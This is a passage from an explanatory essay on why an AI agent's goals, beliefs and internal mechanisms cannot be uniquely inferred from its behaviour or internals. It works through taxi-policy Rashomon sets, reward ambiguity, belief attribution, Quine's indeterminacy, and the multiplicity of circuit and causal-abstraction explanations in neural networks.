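w × b + (1 − w) × o,

where b is the height of the ball, o is the height of the opponent's paddle and w is a fixed number. If the ball and the opponent are always level, the formula gives their shared height for any value of w. An agent with w = 1 follows the ball, and one with w = 0 follows the opponent. An agent with w = 3 would overshoot if the two ever separated. With the ball at height 2 and the opponent at height 1, it would move to height 4. No recording of ordinary play could distinguish these agents.

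### Less detail or a different mechanism?

Two accounts of an agent can differ without conflicting. "The agent moves to its opponent's height" leaves out the arithmetic that finds the opponent on the screen, but would be consistent with a complete description of that arithmetic. By contrast, "the agent follows only the ball" conflicts with "the agent follows only its opponent".

An analyst can avoid the conflict with a vague description. "The agent keeps its paddle level with the play" fits both mechanisms in ordinary games, but an engineer can't use it to predict what will happen when the opponent is invisible.

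### The Rashomon effect

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different variables. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. A *Rashomon set* is a set of such models.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject. It defines two models as belonging to the same Rashomon set if, on every chosen measure of performance, they differ by no more than a chosen threshold, such as one percentage point of accuracy. It attributes this multiplicity to information loss. Data simplify the world, and a finite sample captures only part of that simplified version, so different models fill the gaps differently. Developers' choices then determine which model they get. Some of these choices are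 arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights.

The effect also occurs in models of driving. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained sets of models to predict driving actions. Models that performed about equally well produced significantly different explanations for the same predictions.

Two models with equal accuracy can still behave differently. If each is right 90% of the time, they can disagree in up to 20% of cases, so their explanations may differ because their behaviour does. To rule this out, researchers need to compare agents that behave identically.

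### One hundred taxi policies

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) makes this comparison with a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs before its fuel runs out. Six of the taxi's ten input numbers give the positions of the taxi, the passenger and the destination. The other four give the remaining fuel, whether the passenger is on board, the number of completed jobs, and whether the episode has ended.

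The researchers used a program called Storm to calculate an optimal policy for five jobs. They recorded its action in every state and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed.

Test drives can't prove that two of these networks behave identically, because passengers appear at random places. The researchers therefore used *model checking*, which examines every possible course of events. Their software starts from the taxi's first state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until it finds no new states. This produces a complete map of what can happen under the policy, with probabilities. If two policies have the same map, nobody could tell them apart by watching them do five jobs.

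The 100 policies fell into ten classes, each with its own map. The largest class contained 82 policies, all of which always complete five jobs. The other 18 fail sometimes or always.

For each of the 82, the researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change in each input would affect the network's output, combined the results over all states, and ranked the inputs. The rankings differed. One put fuel second and the taxi's east–west position third, another reversed the two, and a third put the north–south position second. Gross and colleagues conclude that the Rashomon effect occurs in agents, and that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation to trust.

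### Different mechanisms or an unstable measure?

The evidence that the policies behave identically is much stronger than the evidence that they work differently. Ten inputs can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, and a ranking ignores how far apart the scores are. If two inputs score 0.051 and 0.049 in one network, a slight difference in another network's weights can swap their ranks.

The paper lists 21 policies that share their ranking of inputs with at least one other policy. There are nine different rankings among these policies, and the same five inputs take the top five places in all of them. The end-of-episode flag is always first, and whether the passenger is on board is always fifth.

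The flag's first place is a reason to doubt the ranking, because the flag should always have the same value while the taxi is working and so can't help the taxi decide which way to turn. The method measures the effect of tiny changes that never occur in the task, such as fuel going from 3 to 3.01 when it comes in whole units. The result also depends on the units, because a change of 1 covers the flag's whole range but only a small part of the fuel gauge's. The units could explain why the flag ranks so high, but not why the rankings differ between policies, since all the policies use the same units. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that two policies may look identical by one measure and different by another.

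They then took five policies with different rankings and gave them more jobs. The table shows the probability of completing every job.

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

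The networks therefore differ in important ways that were invisible in the five-job task. With seven jobs, a network picked at random from the five succeeds 42% of the time on average, while a majority vote among them always succeeds. With eight jobs, the vote always fails, although Policy 2 sometimes succeeds.

The policies also make different mistakes. When the researchers let Storm choose, in each state, from the actions that at least one of the five policies would take, it found a way to complete all ten jobs with certainty. So in every state reached this way, at least one policy chose a suitable action.

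But the longer task doesn't show that the rankings reflected these differences. Nobody used the rankings to predict which policy would fail, and Gross and colleagues leave the connection between rankings and particular changes to future work. It would be useful to compare policies that share a ranking. If they diverged just as much, the rankings would provide little information about the mechanisms.

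The failures also have a simpler explanation. A longer task probably takes the count of completed jobs beyond its range in the training data. Two networks could use the same method for five jobs and still respond differently to an unfamiliar number. The failures would then show how the networks extrapolate, but would not settle whether they had worked differently on the original task.

### Several goals can explain the same choices

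People often explain an agent's behaviour by what the agent is trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* formalises this by inferring a reward that the behaviour would maximise. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, and some of these rewards are useless as explanations. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient).

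Other rewards in the set are plausible but suggest different goals. Suppose a cleaning robot always goes from the kitchen through the hall to its dock, where its run ends. Future rewards have a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per step. Either of these rewards would explain its route.

| Move | Reward for docking | Reward for reaching the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hall to dock | 1 | 0 |
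| Hall back to kitchen | 0 | −1 |
| Waiting in the hall | 0 | −0.1 |
| Waiting in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |

The trip from the kitchen is worth 0.9 under either reward, since the docking reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 and the hall reward gives 0.9 + 0.9 × 0. Once in the hall, a robot with the hall reward still goes to the dock, because waiting or turning back would be penalised. One analyst could say that the robot wants to reach its dock, and another that it wants to reach the hall and then avoid penalties.

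The hall reward comes from the docking reward by *potential shaping*. This means giving each state s a number Φ(s) and changing the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 1 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen and the dock. Over a whole trip, the added terms cancel except for the one from the starting room. Every route from that room therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the best route does not change.

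### Which ambiguities are harmless?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. An ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result. Potential shaping passes this test when the aim is to predict an optimal agent's actions, because it preserves the best policies in every environment, as long as the discount stays the same. The cleaning robot would respond to a blocked door the same way with either reward.

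Other ambiguities matter only once the environment changes. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a green or a red light with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 1 for either light, while another gets 100 for green and −98 for red. Pulling the lever is worth 1 on average to both agents, so both prefer it to doing nothing, which is worth 0. If the lever later gives green only 10% of the time, pulling it is still worth 1 to the first agent. It is now worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 98 = −78.2 to the second agent, which therefore stops pulling it.

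Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose someone infers a reward from an agent's optimal behaviour, and then the probabilities of what follows some of its actions change. For those actions, the inferred reward could have any average value and still fit the original data. This assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after an action, as it does with the lights.

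Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if an agent's choices include some randomness, observing it pursue the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about that reward. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour in a single environment cannot rule out potential shaping or any change to rewards in situations that the agent never reaches.

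Mistakes can be informative too. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares two courses of action and picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the difference in their total reward and β sets how reliable the person is. With β = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time if d = 1 and 95% of the time if d = 3. Someone who never made a mistake would pick it 100% of the time in both cases, so their choices wouldn't show how much better it was. This only works if the person's mistakes really follow the formula.

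*Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that the same ambiguity affects attempts to reconstruct a language model's training reward from its behaviour.

### Preferences depend on assumptions about rationality

The results so far assume that an agent is good at getting what it wants, or that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown.

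An agent can be modelled as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner. Suppose an agent can go left or right and always goes left. At least three combinations of reward and planner fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
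| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores rewards and always goes left | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes left may want to go left, it may want to avoid going left but always do the opposite of what it wants, or it may want nothing. Similarly, a chess program that always wins could be trying to lose and getting every move wrong. Watching an agent in more environments wouldn't show which interpretation is right, because for any planner and reward that explain its policy, an opposite pair produces the same behaviour everywhere. The opposite reward has every sign reversed, and the opposite planner reverses the signs back before using it.

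Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to single out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that fit must contain enough information to produce the policy, so their description can't be much shorter than the policy's own. Each combination in the table has a description hardly longer than the policy's, because a short program can build it from the policy. A sensible account of a person's wishes and biases is likely to be longer, because it has to describe both separately. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more instructions, so the opposite account is about as simple as the sensible one.

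This argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem arises in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Acting on the inferred preferences could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that a helper who knows nothing about the true reward can't rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

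They conclude that observers need assumptions they can't get from behaviour, for example that a chess player who gives away a queen has made a mistake. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. Developers of an artificial agent also know the reward they used in training. This is useful evidence, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else that led to the same behaviour.

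### Several beliefs can explain the same choices

Knowing what an agent wants still doesn't reveal what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It always picks the treatment it expects to help more patients, and its expectations are correct for its current patients.

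There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps one of these two types, and treatment B helps both. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The existing data don't show how the other three types would respond to either treatment if they had good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit all the data but differ on how these three types would respond.

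| Share helped if everyone has good blood pressure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 80% | 40% |

An AI that believes the first model will choose B, and one that believes the second will choose A. Their past behaviour could be identical.

Behaviour can still narrow the possibilities. In this example, B is certain to help at least the two types with good blood pressure, or 40% of patients. A is known to help one type and might also help the three unknown types, for a total of 80%. Because A might help more patients than B is certain to help, an observer can't rule out A.

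Now suppose that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure. Within this group, A helped patients who made up 50% of the total, and B helped 80%. Even if A helped all of the remaining 10%, it would help only 60% of patients, still fewer than B, so an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that no better test is possible from behaviour alone. If the test doesn't exclude a decision, then under at least one model that fits the data, that decision is better than the alternative.

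By contrast, the method of Richens and colleagues, described earlier, can reconstruct a capable agent's world model because the observer gives the agent many different goals. In their account, any two of policy, goal and world model can be used to work out the third, at least in part, but an observer who has only the policy lacks both the goal and the world model.

### One machine, two sets of beliefs

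Some ambiguity remains even when an observer knows exactly how a system works. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when an observer can treat a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden part of the world. The observer must assign a belief to each state and assume a model of how the world produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if each input moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief matches the result of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities.

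One of their examples is a machine that counts two kinds of input, such as the heads and tails of a coin. An observer can interpret it as estimating how often the coin lands heads, starting with no preference for any value. An observer can also interpret it as deciding between two possible coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. Each head then triples the odds that the coin is the first one, and each tail divides those odds by three.

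Suppose the machine has counted 40 heads and 38 tails. Under the first interpretation, it gives the next toss a 41/80, or 51%, chance of heads, so it believes the coin is nearly fair. Under the second, the two extra heads make the odds 3² to 1, so it is 90% sure that the coin lands heads three times out of four. Both interpretations follow Bayes' rule at every step, and both correctly describe how the machine counts. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the machine's workings can't determine which interpretation is right, though its designer's intentions might.

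Observers can't attribute just any beliefs to any system. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine has finitely many states and any input might take it from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretation is a trivial one in which its beliefs never change.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the idea to goals and actions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. A system counts as solving one if its states represent consistent beliefs and its actions are optimal for those beliefs and a chosen reward. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation. The beliefs only have to be consistent, so an agent can reason perfectly from false beliefs about its environment.

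Actions rule out some interpretations but may leave several. If the counting machine bets on whichever side has come up more often, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess, the bet is optimal under both interpretations. A different bet could distinguish them. Suppose betting money on heads is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is above 60%. After 40 heads and 38 tails, that probability is 51% under the first interpretation, so the machine should not bet. Under the second, it is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, so the machine should bet. But an observer who sees it bet could still keep the first interpretation by supposing that the machine has a different goal.

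### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar argument about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts. Quine argued that the linguist could make either translation fit everything the speakers do by adjusting the translation of other words.

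The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* distinguishes this *indeterminacy of translation* from the *underdetermination* of theories by evidence. A theory is underdetermined when there is a right answer that the evidence doesn't reveal, whereas a translation is indeterminate when there is no further fact to find. The taxi policies are a case of underdetermination, because each network has a definite mechanism whether or not its behaviour reveals it. The counting machine is closer to indeterminacy, because an observer who knows everything about how it works can still interpret it in two ways.

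*Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) explains that Quine's argument depends on the premise that observable behaviour is the only evidence of meaning. Critics often reject this premise and look for evidence in what happens inside the speaker. The philosopher Colin McGinn replies in *Determinacy of Translation* that people do succeed in translating foreign languages, and that Quine's examples cover only some kinds of words. Raatikainen observes in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* that no reply has won wide acceptance.

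Internal evidence is easier to get from a neural network than from a human speaker, because engineers can read and change every number inside the network. Such evidence could distinguish a Pong agent that follows the ball from one that follows its opponent, although internal tests can also be ambiguous.

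## Does looking inside the agent settle which interpretation is right?

Researchers who can intervene on an agent's network can test interpretations of it directly, as well as by watching its behaviour. In Pong, for example, if changing a number in the network that tracks the ball's height never moves the paddle, the agent isn't steering by that number. Such tests rule out many interpretations, but several incompatible ones can still pass them all.

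### Finding a circuit or testing an algorithm

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for explaining a network's mechanism. Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Or they can propose an algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables.

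To check a circuit, researchers run it without the rest of the network. The *circuit error* is the share of test inputs for which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. It equals one minus the circuit's fidelity, so a perfect circuit has an error of 0.

The researchers then interpret the circuit by giving a meaning to each neuron's activations, such as the answer "yes" or "no" to a question about the input. The interpretation is *consistent* if the meanings in each layer determine those in the next as the proposed algorithm requires.

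Suppose a robot stops when exactly one of its two obstacle sensors is on, which is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"). Let x₁ and x₂ be the sensor readings, 1 for on and 0 for off. The first layer of the robot's network computes A = 2x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ + 2x₂. The second layer computes C = A + B and D = A + B − 3, with D set to 0 if the result is negative. The output is (C − 2D)/3, and the robot stops if this is above 0.5.

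| Sensors on | A, B | C, D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Only sensor 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| Only sensor 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3, 3 | 6, 3 | 0 |

An analyst could say that A is at least 2 when sensor 1 is on, and B is at least 2 when sensor 2 is on. In this late-comparison account, the second layer then compares the sensors. C is above 0 if at least one is on, and D is above 0 if both are.

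But A is also above 0 exactly when at least one sensor is on, and B is 3 exactly when both are. On this early-comparison account, the first layer has already compared the sensors and the second only passes on the results. Both accounts fit every row of the table and end with the rule "stop if at least one sensor is on but not both". They are incompatible because they place the comparison in different layers.

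### Interchange interventions

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on one input, called the base, but replace some of its activations with the values they have for another input, called the source. They make the matching change in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree.

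For example, suppose the base is "only sensor 2 is on" and the source is "both are on." In the base, C is 3 and D is 0, and the robot stops. Copying the source's value of D into the base changes D to 3, so the output becomes (3 − 6)/3 = −1 and the robot keeps going. In the algorithm, the matching change sets "both are on" to true while "at least one is on" stays true. Under the rule, the robot then also keeps going, so the outputs agree. They agree for all 16 pairs of base and source, an accuracy of 100%.

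The same kind of test can separate the two accounts of the first layer. When the base is "neither" and the source is "only sensor 2", copying A gives A = 1 and B = 0. The output is 1/3, so the robot keeps going. The late-comparison account predicts this correctly, but the early-comparison account predicts that the robot will stop, because A now indicates that at least one sensor is on. Over all 16 pairs, the late-comparison account is right 14 times (87.5%) and the early-comparison account 11 times (69%).

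An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Researchers usually treat high interchange intervention accuracy as evidence of causal abstraction.

### Thousands of explanations for a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR and counted the explanations that met these standards. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit.

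They found 85 circuits with no error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, not counting any already included in a broader mapping. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

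These counts include some minor variations. For example, a perfect circuit that still works with a harmless extra connection counts as two circuits. But these variations cannot explain why two different algorithms both passed every interchange test. The counts are also too low in one respect, because the circuit-first search ignored gates that might be spread over several neurons.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and networks of different sizes. The table gives the median number of explanations, leaving out networks for which they found none.

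| Strategy | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. For these larger counts, the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the true totals for the circuit-first strategy are higher.

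Choosing the simplest explanation would not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one.

When networks of a fixed size were trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four, with no clear change after that. The number may have fallen because a network with more to do has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can do the same job. Large language models learn a huge range of tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they are less ambiguous than the toy networks.

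But larger networks have more valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues could not test every circuit in a large network, but they trained a network bigger than their toy ones to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They accept that language models differ greatly from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

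### Rival explanations or samples of one mechanism?

Two circuits that look different are rival explanations if they predict different results for some input or intervention, as "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent" do in Pong. If their predictions never differ, they may be two incomplete samples of the same mechanism.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) looked for this difference in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a series of random words, repeated the first five, and tested whether the model continued with the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed set.

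They used an automated method to find the circuits. For each connection between a model's components, it replaces the signal with the one from a scrambled prompt and removes the connection if the output hardly changes. Three searches for each model and each set of words produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two circuits for different ranges shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so someone comparing the diagrams might conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

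Further tests did not support this conclusion. The researchers added the connections that appeared in only one range's circuits to a core shared by all ranges. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other ranges was 81% to 97% of the gain on the range the connections came from. Only 1% to 2% of these supposedly specialised connections turned up in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the core. In interchange interventions, activations from one frequency range could also substitute for those from another.

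A null result like this could mean the tests were too weak to detect a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the network, and the researchers' method detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.

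The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but those found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. If they are right, the smaller circuits left out parts of a shared mechanism, and an analyst who published one of them as the model's copying circuit would have described that mechanism incompletely.

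The way researchers run a circuit can hide such gaps. Many studies keep all outgoing connections from each component in the circuit, including those the search did not select. In these experiments, doing so raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### When different neurons have the same effect

Researchers also explain a model's answers by pointing to groups of neurons. The company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but removing other groups might have produced the same change.

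In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Yavuz tested this with similar two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

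Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Yavuz measured the model's confidence by how far the correct answer's score was ahead of the intermediate answer's. Such pairs of subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 points, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

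Simple addition could explain the pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1 point. If the lead is 2.5 points, any three neurons can overturn it, so the group divides into four separate subsets that can each change the answer. If the lead is 8.5 points, overturning it takes nine neurons, and any two subsets of nine must overlap. The real neurons differed in strength, but their effects roughly added up. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one distributed mechanism rather than rival explanations.

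Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the choice of replacement activations also matters. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's lead for the correct answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. But giving them the values they had for other capital questions made almost no difference, because those values hardly varied. The answer depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. An analyst who had only set them to zero could easily have concluded that they represented a specific city, such as Paris.

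### Dormant pathways

A variable can also be spread over several neurons. In the robot's network, A + B is always three times the number of sensors that are on, but neither A nor B alone is proportional to that number. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They replace one or more of these numbers with those from the source input, convert the list back into activations and let the network continue. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a linear map to make interchange intervention accuracy as high as possible (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*). The linear map works roughly like a rotation, and each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

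In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that such a swap can produce the expected output through a *dormant pathway*, a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one layer of a Pong agent contains three numbers. The first is the ball's height, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary play. The third is the height of the opponent's paddle. The agent moves its own paddle to

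2 × second number + third number.

In ordinary play, the ball and the opponent are level, so the layer contains (1, 0, 1) when both are at height 1 and (3, 0, 3) when both are at height 3. We use height 1 as the base and height 3 as the source, and replace the base's value along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally with the source's value. The first two numbers each rise by half the difference between the heights, giving (2, 1, 1). The paddle then moves to 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would if the agent read its target from that direction.

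The swap works for any pair of heights, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But in ordinary play the third number controls the paddle, and the swap doesn't change that number. The swap works only because it gives the second number a value that number never normally has.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines a cause. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that researchers could still use the explanations to predict and control the network's output. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute.

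In the Pong example, the direction that combines the first two numbers is enough to control the paddle. But an engineer who used it to explain the agent would conclude that the agent follows the ball, and would wrongly expect the agent to cope with an invisible opponent.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues show that the problem gets much worse if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, they prove that if a network solves a task, *any* algorithm that solves the same task can be aligned with it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

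| Assumption | How realistic is it? |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True of text and digital images |
| In every layer, different inputs produce different activations | Almost certain in untrained language models of the standard design, if rounding is ignored |
| From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice |
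| The algorithm's variables fit into the layers in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network always solves the task | Depends on the network and the task |

The first layer of the robot's network illustrates the proof. It has two neurons, so a map turns its activations into two new numbers. One represents a variable in the algorithm and the other is spare. The four inputs produce four different activations, so the map can give each a label from 1 to 4 and use that label for both numbers. The first input becomes (1, 1), the second becomes (2, 2), and so on. The label identifies the input, so it determines the variable's value, whatever the variable is.

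An interchange intervention combines the variable from one input with the spare number from another, for example (2, 4). No ordinary input produces any of the 12 mixed pairs, so the map can convert each one into any activation not already in use. Each pair identifies the inputs the researchers combined, and therefore what the algorithm would output. The map converts the pair into an activation that makes the network give that output.

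Every test then succeeds, because the map is a lookup table that already contains the right answers. The full proof extends this to an infinite list of inputs and works through the network layer by layer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Finding one by training is harder, so Sutter and colleagues tested what happens in practice. In their task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must classify whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For two of the three algorithms they tried, linear maps scored much lower in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables became harder to find there. With more powerful, non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Even on untrained networks, the most powerful map scored over 80% for an algorithm that checks each pair separately.

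For the third algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, no type of map scored much above 50%. The most powerful map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to act as a lookup table that large.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on a task in which a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick one. Non-linear maps achieved 100% accuracy for this algorithm even on language models with random starting weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so it doesn't cover this case.

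### Powerful maps and weak evidence

A high score is evidence for an algorithm only if the score would have been lower if the network had used a different one. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. Each network saw three pairs of objects. The correct answer was "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. This is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". They trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then tested both formulas on each network's second layer.

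| Formula the network learned | Linear map: correct formula | Linear map: other formula | Non-linear map: either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| q and (p or r) | About 100% | About 65% | 100% |

The linear maps identified the right formula both times, but a near-perfect score from the non-linear maps gave almost no reason to prefer one formula to the other. This comparison is more informative than the results from untrained models because the correct answer was known in advance.

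A map can also be too simple. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map will miss it, and researchers will wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between too simple and too powerful a map the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A similar problem arises with the probes used to read activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the answers, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

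Changes during training give some indirect support for simple maps. As a 410-million-parameter language model was trained, a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the name task, while the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can add something the model lacks.

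### The defence of causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but defend the approach. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical objects run almost any program, if "running" a program is defined loosely enough. Geiger also co-authored both the published version of the dormant-pathway paper and the reply to it.

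Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map aligns the two, because the map would in principle let people control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they distinguish implementation from good explanation, and argue that many true claims about which algorithm a network implements explain little.

Two small circuits illustrate this. Both decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The step-by-step circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The shortcut circuit checks the first pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no component for "the second pair matches", but this can still be inferred, because the second pair matches exactly when the result for the first pair agrees with the final answer.

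A map can therefore align the shortcut circuit with the step-by-step algorithm. But to change one of the algorithm's variables, researchers may have to replace several of the circuit's rules at once, whereas a step-by-step circuit would need only one new value. Geiger and colleagues understand why people would deny that the shortcut circuit really uses the algorithm, and they think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

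They think a good explanation should help predict what a system will do with new inputs, and that it is more likely to do so if the map picks out variables that are natural to the network. They see this as one reason to use linear maps, since later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information. Other research has used linear maps to locate variables in language models that compare prices, which helped predict how the models would handle variations such as prices in Turkish lira.

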